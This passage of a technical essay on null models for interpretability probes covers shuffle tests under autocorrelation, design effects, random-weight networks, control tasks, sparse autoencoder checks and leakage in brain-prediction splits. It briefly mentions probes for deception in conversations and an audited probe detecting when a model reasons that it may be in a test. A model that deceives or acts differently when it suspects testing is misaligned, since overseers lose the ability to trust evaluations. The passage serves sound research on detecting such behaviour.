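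When the condition fails, a shuffle test can give a p-value that is much too small. Suppose the first five of ten consecutive tokens have the label 0 and the last five have the label 1, while an unrelated activation happens to rise steadily along the text. There are 252 ways to order five 0s and five 1s, and only the real order puts all the 1s on the five highest activations, so a shuffle test gives a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004. But if the labels always come in two runs of five, only two orders are possible, and the p-value should be 1/2.

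The same error arises whenever a label changes slowly along a document, a conversation, a training run or a spatial grid. For example, an angry user tends to stay angry for several turns. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe's accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.84 over 32 copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate strongly with that accuracy, and the correlation would look significant in a test that shuffles the 32 values.

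Prompts that a researcher samples independently and labels one by one do satisfy the condition. Their order in the file is arbitrary, so there is no meaningful autocorrelation to reproduce with a random series. Shuffling the labels also keeps the real activations, with their distributions and correlations, which generated series would only approximate. Matched random series therefore add nothing to a test of association here. An association is still a modest finding, since in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) even an untrained network scored higher than all 1,000 label shuffles.

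The shuffle test requires only that the labels be exchangeable. If a researcher assigns labels to tokens by independent coin flips, the test is valid however smoothly the activations vary from token to token.

Some datasets allow only certain exchanges. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) re-examined a published probe built from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. The probe's direction is the average difference between the two versions' activations:

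(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

If the difference within a pair has no meaning, the order of the two versions is arbitrary, so the appropriate null model flips the sign of each difference at random. Shuffling all 408 prompts would break up the pairs and test a different estimator. Directions with no content reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format, and exceeded them in two of eight cases. The scoring rule takes the best layer and counts a reversed prediction as a success, which raises the chance level above 0.5 and makes such results easier to get.

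### How long activations stay similar along a text

Labels for individual tokens are often smooth. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how smooth activations are in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They centred and scaled the activations, then averaged the dot product between the activation vectors of tokens a given distance apart. The sum of these averages over all distances increased with depth in every model, so deeper layers are generally smoother.

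One part of this similarity fades as the tokens get further apart, while the other stays constant throughout a document because each document has its own average activation. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled token positions within each document, only the constant part remained. When they instead subtracted each document's average, the remaining autocorrelation stopped growing about halfway through the network.

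A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features, many of which people can interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's signal remains in the activations after the tokens that triggered it and fades more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that a weighted sum of the activation vectors for the preceding 500 tokens can reproduce up to 80 percent of the variance of the current one. This is far more than geometry alone would produce, since 500 unrelated directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would capture about an eighth of a random vector's variance.

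They also found that activations, unlike the random series that climate scientists use, are not stationary. The autocorrelation of activations depends on position in the text, and the number of dimensions they occupy grows as the text goes on. An AR(1) or phase-randomised series has the same autocorrelation at every position, so it would misrepresent both the beginning and the end of a document.

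### How many independent observations a set of documents holds

Survey statisticians have a simple correction for observations that come in groups. Suppose each document contributes m tokens, and any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of r. The variance of the overall average is then larger than for independent tokens by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

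If each token has a correlation of r with the m − 1 other tokens in its document, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where the 1 is the token's own variance. The effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by the design effect. For 100 documents of 50 tokens with r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 tokens are equivalent to about 318 independent observations.

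Increasing the length of each document to 500 tokens raises the total only to 332, and no length can raise it above 100/0.3, or about 333. Adding another 100 documents would double the total.

For a correlation between an activation and a label, r is the product of two within-document correlations, one for the activation and one for the label. This is the same rule as the product ab for two autocorrelated series. Some examples, with the activation's own correlation at 0.3:

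| Label | Within-document correlation of the label | Effective sample size of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole document | 1 | 318 |
| Somewhat persistent | 0.3 | 924 |
| Independent from token to token | 0 | 5,000 |

A researcher who treats 5,000 tokens as independent will call a correlation of 0.028 significant at the 5 percent level. If the label applies to whole documents and r is 0.3, about 62 percent of unrelated activation dimensions will pass this threshold. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 2,500 false positives instead of the expected 205.

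The formula is an approximation because it treats all pairs of tokens in a document as equally correlated, which matches the constant part of the similarity that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured but not the part that fades. The value of r has to be estimated separately for each dimension or probe score.

When labels apply to whole documents, shuffling them across documents avoids having to estimate r. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) makes this argument for a different problem, finding words that are unusually common in one collection of texts. People build such collections document by document, so differences that would be extreme under token-by-token sampling can often occur by chance. The documents are exchangeable only if each could equally well have come from either collection, which may be false if one collection has much longer documents. The test also needs enough documents.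 Eight documents with four of each label allow only 70 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.014.

### Networks trained on physical equations

The clearest failure of a shuffle test comes from networks that solve equations for heat, waves and moving fronts. Such a network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution there, such as a temperature. Its training penalises outputs that violate the equation. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) recorded the activations of these networks on a grid of 200 positions and 100 time points, then tested whether they encode physical quantities such as the steepness of a shock wave. It calculated these quantities from independent solutions of the equations because the network's own output is a linear function of the last layer's activations, which would have made it an unfair target.

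Patil and colleagues measured how well each quantity matched individual features from a sparse autoencoder, and how well a ridge probe could predict it from the whole layer. They fitted both on a random 80 percent of the 20,000 grid points and scored them on the other 4,000. A permutation test, which shuffles a quantity's values across the grid, was useless because every quantity passed it. Every Z score was above 5, meaning that the real result was more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average.

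If the 4,000 points were independent, accidental correlations with a single feature would have a standard deviation of 0.016, and a correlation of 0.08 would have a Z score of 5. But both surfaces are smooth, and even unrelated smooth surfaces can easily have a correlation far above 0.08.

Patil and colleagues therefore used other networks as the null model. For each of the six equations used to develop the method, they ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations, whose activations are also smooth functions of position and time. The probe results exceeded the 95th percentile of these networks for 16 of 25 physical quantities, and the best single feature did so for 13. The nine quantities that fell short with the probe had passed the shuffle test, even though networks that had never learned the equation could match the result.

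A network can contain the information even when its probe fails this stricter comparison. For the heat equation, probes reached an R² close to 1 on every network, trained or not, and the network trained on that equation had solved it with an error of 0.1 percent. The solution was so smooth that a probe can reconstruct it from the activations of almost any network of this shape.

Independent random series would have been a poor substitute for these networks' activations. The last layer has 128 units, but their activations vary along only about three to five effective dimensions. A probe given 128 independent smooth series might predict a smooth target better than one given the real activations, simply because it would have many more distinct shapes to combine.

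The study's random split is a weakness because nearly every test point has training points beside it. This probably matters little, because a linear probe with 128 inputs cannot fit much local detail from 16,000 training points, and the comparison networks had the same advantage.

### Circular shifts for a television series

At least one study has applied a smoothness-preserving null model to network activations in a setting close to the climate problem. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) examines networks trained on electrical brain recordings. These networks were given recordings from six people who had watched 180 minutes of a television series, while vision and language networks were given the matching video and captions. One measure finds the five time windows most similar to a given window in each of two networks, then counts how many windows appear in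 both sets.

Windows next to each other in time usually have similar activations in both networks, so some overlap is automatic. Waehner and colleagues therefore used circular shifts as their null model, because a full shuffle would have removed this overlap.

For one family of brain-recording networks, the raw overlap with a family of vision networks increased with the size of the brain-recording network, but the overlap after shifting increased at a similar rate. Almost all the comparisons still exceeded the null model, so the networks did share some content, though the excess did not grow consistently with size. Without the shifts, the increase in raw overlap would have looked like evidence that larger networks converge on the same representation.

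### Shuffled test sets and brain recordings

Smooth data also make test scores unreliable when researchers choose test examples at random. Neuroscientists often fit regressions that predict brain recordings from a language model's activations for the same text. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one dataset. They had split the data at random, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training and test sets.

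Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, compared GPT2-XL with a baseline that contains no information about language. The baseline gives each sentence a set of numbers that overlaps with those of nearby sentences in the same passage and shares nothing with those of other passages. With random splits, it predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL in both experiments, and accounted for 82 and 63 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

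The baseline interpolates between neighbouring sentences, much as Kaplan's smooth random series interpolated between years. When researchers hold out whole passages, the test sentences have no neighbours in the training set, and the baseline's score falls to zero. Climate scientists cannot remove neighbours as completely because their 149 years are, in effect, a single passage.

Random splits can also reverse conclusions about where a network holds information. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best under random splits, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. The layers' scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

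Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to three datasets and dozens of models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, GPT2-XL still predicted brain responses significantly better than the baseline, so its activations contained some relevant information. But the reported link between a model's skill at predicting the next word and its brain score disappeared among models that take context into account. With random splits, that link had been significant in 6 of 12 analyses.

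Holding out whole documents does not remove dependence on position in the text. A model that used only position and word rate performed about as well as GPT2-XL on two of the three datasets. Every passage has a beginning and an end, so a pattern tied to position carries over from training passages to test passages. A probe for deception in long conversations could have the same problem if deceptive replies tend to come late. Lubana and colleagues found that activations also change with position, so the probe could score well by detecting how late a reply comes.

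These results do not discredit brain prediction in general. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found random splits in only one. A detailed review of an earlier version of their paper, in *Open reviews* (2025), agrees that such splits are wrong for autocorrelated data but warns against condemning the whole field for these errors. It also suggests stricter tests, such as using test words absent from the training data and restarting the language model's context at the boundary between training and test data. Restarting the context matters for probes too, because if the first half of a document is in the training set and the second half in the test set, the activations for the second half depend on the first half.

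### Related prompts in training and test sets

Separate prompts can be related even though they have no order in time. Researchers often write several versions of one question, and a random split spreads those versions across the training and test sets. The resulting leakage can raise or lower the score.

*Learning to Read Out* gives an example of moderate inflation. Its probe sorts the tokens in a language model's vocabulary into categories. With a random split, 37 percent of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training set. Keeping tokens that differed only in capital letters or spaces on the same side of the split lowered typical accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841.

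Leakage instead lowered accuracy in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026). The data are pairs of nearly identical prompts, only one of which supplies text that conflicts with what the model learned in training. A random split often put a test prompt's near-copy in the training set, with the opposite label. A probe that relied on this resemblance would give the wrong answer, and accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244. Keeping both prompts of a pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. Someone who chose a layer by its score on the random split could have chosen a poor one.

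Leakage can be present without explaining a result. *PRISM* (2026) audited a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025, which detects sentences where a model reasons that it may be in a test. In a split rebuilt from the released code, 194 of 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training set, and 676 of all 1,370 test examples had their paired example in the training set. Yet a classifier that only counted words reached 96.5 percent accuracy on the leaky split and 96.0 percent after the auditors removed both problems. Its strongest clues included the words "test" and "hypothetical". Leakage therefore explained little of the word counter's success. The more serious problem for the original probe, whose reported accuracy was 95.1 percent, is that vocabulary alone was enough to identify these sentences.

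### What researchers can do with a network but not with the climate

Probe researchers can rerun the whole process that produced the activations, as well as collect more documents. Patil and colleagues trained 36 networks, three from different random starting points for each of 12 equations, and ran all their experiments in about three and a half hours on one graphics card.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models, five on each of five collections of text or computer code. On one set of brain recordings, the models trained on English stories had an average correlation of 0.122 with held-out responses, compared with 0.069 for those trained on code and 0.064 for untrained networks. Parra counted each separately trained model as one independent observation, so the smoothness of the recordings could not inflate the sample size in this comparison.

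He also altered the networks directly. When he copied all twelve processing blocks from a model trained on stories into models trained on code, the brain scores stayed low. Copying the input vectors for tokens and positions along with the first four blocks raised the scores to the level of the story-trained model. This suggests that the blocks depend on compatible inputs, although he used only one donor model. Climate scientists can run similar experiments on simulated climates and living trees, but they can't intervene on the medieval climate.

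A probe researcher can sometimes remove the dependence in advance. For example, to study how a network represents an instruction, they can collect unrelated documents, add the instruction to a randomly chosen half, and record one activation vector from each document. The labels are then exchangeable by design, so an ordinary shuffle of the labels gives a valid p-value.

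## Random-weight networks and random labels as null models for probes

Shuffling the labels can test whether a probe's target is related to the activations, but not whether training produced that relationship, because even an untrained network's activations preserve much of the information in the text. Interpretability researchers therefore use several other null models, each suited to a different claim.

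| Null model | What it changes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which label belongs to which example | Activations and labels are related |
| Control task | Each word gets one random label | The probe does more than memorise a label for each word |
| Random-weight network | All the network's weights | Training made the target easier to predict |
| Trained embeddings, random later layers | Weights after the embeddings | The later layers add to what the embeddings contain |
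| Network trained on something else | The training data or task | This particular training matters |

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that a network looks up for each token before the first layer.

### Random labels for words

Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can tag them correctly just by recognising the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise pairs of words and tags. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "run" always a plural noun. The network cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from the network's activations and memorise its tag, and it can only guess the tags of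 words missing from its training data.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
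| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Its advantage on real tags could easily come from memorisation. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and penalties on large weights could raise it with little loss of accuracy on real tags.

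Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent. Its accuracy on random tags differed more, at 71.2 against 65.2 percent, so the probe was more selective on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps with both tasks, so its higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

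*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected to the assumption that activations cannot contain the random labels. It tested a method that prompts the language model to produce the tags itself. This method had the lowest selectivity of those compared, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The objection has some merit, because activations that identify a word also determine its random tag. High control accuracy may therefore come from activations that identify words clearly as well as from a probe that memorises easily. Selectivity is also a difference between two accuracies, with no threshold for significance.

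Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, but the term is now used more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes them as random labels assigned to inputs, without requiring one label per word. If each input is a separate prompt that occurs only once, memorising the random labels of the training prompts doesn't help with the held-out ones. Average control accuracy is then at chance for both simple and complex probes, so selectivity is how far the probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds chance.

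*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses such a control on networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It moves each sequence's whole run of labels to another sequence, which preserves the labels' order and their dependence on position, and so avoids the false positives that a token-by-token shuffle would produce. Over ten shuffles, the average control accuracies were within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy expected from position alone, while the real probes were between 94 and 100 percent accurate. This is strong evidence that the activations are related to the state, but it doesn't measure how well the probe could memorise.

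### Untrained networks as a baseline

Hewitt and Liang recount a 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who found that probes tagged parts of speech almost as accurately on untrained networks as on trained ones. Trained networks gave clearly higher accuracy only when the probe had less training data. With plenty of data, a probe can learn the tag of nearly every common word from any activations that identify the word.

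Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison, passing ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained network. A linear probe on the result reached 96.3 percent, nearly the same as on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was only 20.6, compared with 31.4 on the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity with the untrained network. Accuracy differed more between the networks on a task that requires the rest of the sentence, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. It was 79.9 percent on the untrained network and 84.5 and 89.7 percent on ELMo's two layers.

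Current language models show the same pattern. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for small sets of activation dimensions that pick out related tokens, and repeats the search on a randomly initialised copy of each model.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
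| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the random copy has about a third of the trained Qwen model's margin over chance. The paper attributes the random copy's above-chance score to similarities between the input embeddings, which survive the random layers. Training clearly matters here, but one random copy per model cannot show how much the score varies from copy to copy.

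Parra used three untrained networks as a reference for his brain scores and stressed that they are "not a chance level", since an untrained network already has a tokenizer, positional information and attention to earlier words. Three networks were too few for a powerful test. On two sets of brain recordings, all five networks trained on English stories scored higher than all three untrained ones. The probability of such complete separation by chance, in either direction, is 0.036. But the planned test, which also accounted for variation among the untrained networks and for multiple comparisons, gave a p-value of 0.145.

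### Three experiments with 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a more thorough comparison. For each of three probing tasks, it generated 100 networks with random weights, fitted a new probe to every layer of each, and compared the ten-fold cross-validation scores with those from the trained network. The p-value for a layer is essentially the share of random networks on which the probe scores at least as high as on the trained network.

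The first task was to classify 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The linear probe used activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, averaged over each sentence. The probe was much more accurate than guessing at every layer. The trained BERT's advantage over versions with random weights tended to grow in the later layers, but it was not statistically significant at any layer.

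The result concerns one method of reading BERT, so it does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Averaging over the sentence hides much of what a trained network could add. An untrained network can also pass on the presence of words such as "awful", which may be enough to classify many reviews.

For the second task, the probe identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only these layers scored significantly above the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. According to the paper, the other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already available from the token embeddings and survives the random layers.

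The third task tested a well-known claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models represent where places are. A ridge probe estimated each place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, averaged over the tokens of the place's name. This time, the 100 random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, and only the later layers were random.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers, with a Z score of about 25. Pythia's later layers therefore make location easier to predict than random layers would, but a large part of what the probe can use is already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also trained, so this comparison does not measure everything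 the model has learned about geography. Measuring that would require a comparison with a network whose embeddings are random too.

Even a small improvement in R² can give a Z score of 25 if the random networks all score nearly the same. This Z score also doesn't account for the variation that would come from training Pythia again or choosing different places.

### Why an untrained network predicts well

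The film reviews provide the simplest illustration. A network with random embeddings assigns each word a list of random numbers. Suppose there are 768 of them, as in BERT, with an average of zero and a variance of 1/768. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives about 1 for a word paired with itself. For two different words the result is about 0, typically within 0.04. If the probe's input is the average over a review, the same calculation for two reviews gives approximately

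Σ (share of word w in the first review) × (share of word w in the second review)

where the sum runs over all words. This is a measure of how many words the reviews have in common.

Kaplan showed for random series that the predictions of ridge regression depend on the predictors only through such products between observations. A ridge probe on this network therefore predicts the label of a new review from the labels of training reviews with similar words. Suppose the training data are "dull slow film", with the label −1, and "warm funny film", with the label +1. Each review has an overlap of 1/3 with itself and 1/9 with the other. With no penalty, ridge regression gives the reviews weights of −4.5 and +4.5. A new review, "slow dull plot", has an overlap of 2/9 with the first and none with the second, so the prediction is

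(2/9) × (−4.5) + 0 × 4.5 = −1

The probe correctly classifies a negative review even though the network has never been trained. It fails on "tedious and overlong", predicting 0, because the phrase shares no words with the reviews used to train the probe. A probe on a trained network could still succeed if the network gave "tedious" and "dull" similar activations.

Layers with random weights extend this idea. If x is a layer's input, each unit multiplies it by its own random weights wⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function g, so its activation is g(wⱼ·x). With many units, the average product of two inputs' activations approaches a fixed function of those inputs:

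(1/p) Σ g(wⱼ·x) g(wⱼ·x′) → K(x, x′)

Statisticians call K a kernel. The probe's prediction approaches

ŷ(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where xᵢ are the training inputs, y their labels, and K inside the brackets is the table of similarities between them. This is kernel regression. It has the same form as the interpolation Kaplan derived, but predicts from similar texts instead of neighbouring years.

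For a layer that replaces negative values with zero, a common choice of g, the kernel has an exact formula. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle between their activations is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Inputs that were more similar before the layer remain more similar after it, so much of the original structure survives, but the differences shrink. Two unrelated inputs with a cosine of 0 have a cosine of 0.32 after one random layer and 0.49 after two. For inputs that start with a cosine of 0.5, the figures are 0.61 and 0.68. The gap between related and unrelated inputs therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.19 after two layers, and a penalised probe has more trouble telling them apart. This may be one reason random layers reduced the R² for Pythia's place names, although the formula leaves out attention and the connections that carry a layer's input directly to its output.

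The limit also helps explain why random networks can have very similar scores. In a wide network the individual weights average out, so every random copy gives nearly the same kernel. Scoring a hundred copies is then much like scoring one rival predictor a hundred times, as with Kaplan's very smooth random series.

Unlike the random series in the climate test, which are generated without any information about temperature, an untrained network's activations usually do contain information about the target, because the network receives the same text as the trained one. If a probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one, the result does not show that training made the target easier to read. The trained network may still contain the information, as the network that had solved the heat equation did.

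Training can even put a network at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it can reduce the number of directions that carry a substantial part of the variation in the network's activations. With fewer such directions, a probe has fewer ways to fit an arbitrary target. Parra estimated that untrained networks had the equivalent of 62 to 83 of these directions, while those trained on English stories had at most about 26 and those trained on machine code had only two or three.

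*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests random rotations of the activations as a null model that takes less compute than random weights, but rotation alone does not work for a ridge probe on the whole layer. The probe depends on products between observations, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it makes exactly the same predictions as before unless the researcher rescales each activation afterwards. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual activation dimensions, because they mix the dimensions together.

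### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, have no labels to shuffle. Researchers often evaluate them by having a language model describe each feature and scoring how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this score depends on the network having been trained.

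They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each one, they trained autoencoders on the finished model, on the model before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these copies kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so it could not recognise repeated words.

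In the largest model, the description scores of trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with random vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in smaller models. This fits an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores did separate trained from random one-layer networks. How the random weights were generated also mattered. On several standard measures, the copies with matched mean and variance were closer to the trained model than the model from before training was. Random-weight networks, like random series, are therefore a family of null models, and researchers need to specify which one they used.

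Heap and colleagues did find a clear difference in what the features respond to. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though producing it requires no learning. They concluded that average description scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found learned computations, but did not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

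*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, followed up on this result using the tenth layer of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The description scores were only slightly higher for the trained network than for the untrained one. The gap was much larger in most tests that use labelled data, such as classifying texts using a few features. A direct probe on the activations was 94 percent accurate for the trained network and 84 percent accurate for the untrained one.

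The untrained network did better on one labelled test, which measures how much a probe's accuracy changes when researchers remove selected features. *SAEBench* cautions that such changes are hard to compare between networks whose probes start from different accuracies. Overall, the results support Heap and colleagues' criticism of description scores but also show that labelled tests can detect the effects of training.

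Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They either fixed parts of it at random values or let its feature directions move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma and Llama models. These autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

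The underlying language models were fully trained, so this comparison tests the contribution of the autoencoder's learned directions. Some of the restrictions are also looser than they sound. The limited-movement version keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction, so the permitted movement is enough to learn a great deal.

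Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control using artificial activations that combined 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. All four recovered mostly the common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least when the real features resemble these artificial ones.

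*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that replacing a real autoencoder with a random projection clearly lowered scores on all six benchmarks it examined. But the random projection still had an accuracy of about 0.74 on two text-classification tests, which someone unaware of this baseline could mistake for a weak but meaningful result.

Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and see whether the same features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Word fragments were mentioned in 39 percent of the descriptions of features that almost never reappeared, compared with 11 percent for features that nearly always did. GPT-5 could tell which of these two groups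 a feature belonged to from its description alone, with 88 percent accuracy. The features that almost never reappeared also contributed much less to the autoencoder's reconstruction.

### Networks trained on something else

Training changes a network in ways that have little to do with any particular target, such as reducing the number of directions its activations use. A network trained on other data shares some of these changes, so it can match the probed network more closely than an untrained one does. Patil and colleagues used this comparison to test whether networks that solve physical equations represent the separate terms of those equations.

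They examined three equations with an advection term, which describes how a quantity is carried along, and a diffusion term, which describes how it spreads out. Before training the networks, they recorded five predictions and the rules for scoring them. One prediction was that a ridge probe's R² for each term would be at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile for 23 comparison networks. Five of those networks were untrained, and the other 18 were trained on other equations, which six of them failed to learn.

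| Equation | Term | R², network trained on it | R², 95th percentile of comparison networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| Burgers | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 |
| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 |

All five predictions held. One, a negative control, was that the result for the size of the solution would not exceed that of the comparison networks by the required margin, because almost any such network can represent this size. Recording the margin and the null model in advance prevented anyone from choosing whichever comparison gave the best result.

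Patil and colleagues then considered whether the probe could calculate the terms from the network's own solution. A formula using only position, time and that solution reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.96 for the advection terms, so the probe's high scores for those terms are not very surprising. For the diffusion terms, the formula reached only 0.36 to 0.70, well below the probe's scores. The comparison is approximate because the formula had 20 inputs and the probe had 128, but the diffusion terms are the better evidence that these networks represent parts of their equations.

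Parra also compared language models trained on English stories with 20 trained on computer code and his three untrained ones. On brain recordings of people reading 1,000 separate sentences, the average correlation was 0.325 for the networks trained on English, 0.266 for those trained on code and 0.274 for the untrained ones. The difference from the code networks was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference from the untrained networks was almost as large but not significant, because there were only three of them. On two other sets of brain recordings, training on English gave no significant advantage over training on code.

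Few researchers can afford to train 20 comparison networks at the size of a current language model. Copies saved earlier in training are a cheaper option where the developer has released them, as with Pythia. They share the trained network's architecture, tokenizer and data, so comparing the network with them tests what later training added. But an early copy may already have learned the target, so a probe that does no better on the trained network than on the early copy could still be detecting something the network learned in its first few thousand steps.

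## How to run the test on a weak probe signal

Each null model tests a different claim, so a researcher with a weak probe result should usually run several of them on the same analysis. The full procedure has nine steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose one score on held-out data.
3. Split the data by document, or into blocks if there is only one long record.
4. Fit a baseline that predicts the target from its own persistence and from surface features of the text.
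5. Choose several null models, from weak to strong.
6. Repeat the entire analysis on every random draw, including the choice of layer and penalty.
7. Calculate a p-value for each null model.
8. Run a positive control.
9. Report the result for every null model.

The researcher should settle the first five steps before seeing any held-out scores. Otherwise they can easily end up choosing whichever score or null model makes the result significant.

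### The claim, the score and the split

Which null models are relevant depends on the claim. The claim that the activations are related to the user's frustration requires a comparison with random targets. The claim that the network learned to represent frustration also requires a comparison with untrained networks, and the claim that the activations reveal more about frustration than the words do requires a baseline fitted to the words alone.

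The claim also limits which activations the probe may use. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to use a model's activations to detect whether it had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Seeing the questions makes a model better at answering them, and the activations at the answer reflect how well the model predicts it. A probe on those activations might therefore detect only that the model does well on the benchmark, which researchers can measure without a probe. So Braun's main analysis uses the activations at the last token before the answer.

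R² suits a continuous target and AUROC a yes-or-no label. Someone who calculates several scores and reports the best one has run several tests.

Texts that share a document, template or source question belong on the same side of the split. Any data used to choose the layer, the penalty or a classification threshold count as training data, even if the probe's weights were not fitted to them.

### A baseline for persistence and surface features

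The baseline should use whatever information will be available when the probe is used. If a moderator will already have rated the earlier turns of a conversation, the baseline should predict each rating from the previous ones. If there will be no ratings, it can use only the turn's position in the conversation and the text.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six simple text features, such as answer length and the number of negations and hedges, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. These features alone gave an AUROC of 0.715. A truthfulness probe that scored 0.72 on the same answers would be weak evidence that the model represents truth.

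Some probes do much better than the text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict three aspects of the capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes for a Llama model predicted all three correctly 60 percent of the time. The rate was 36 to 39 percent for three text baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings from another model.

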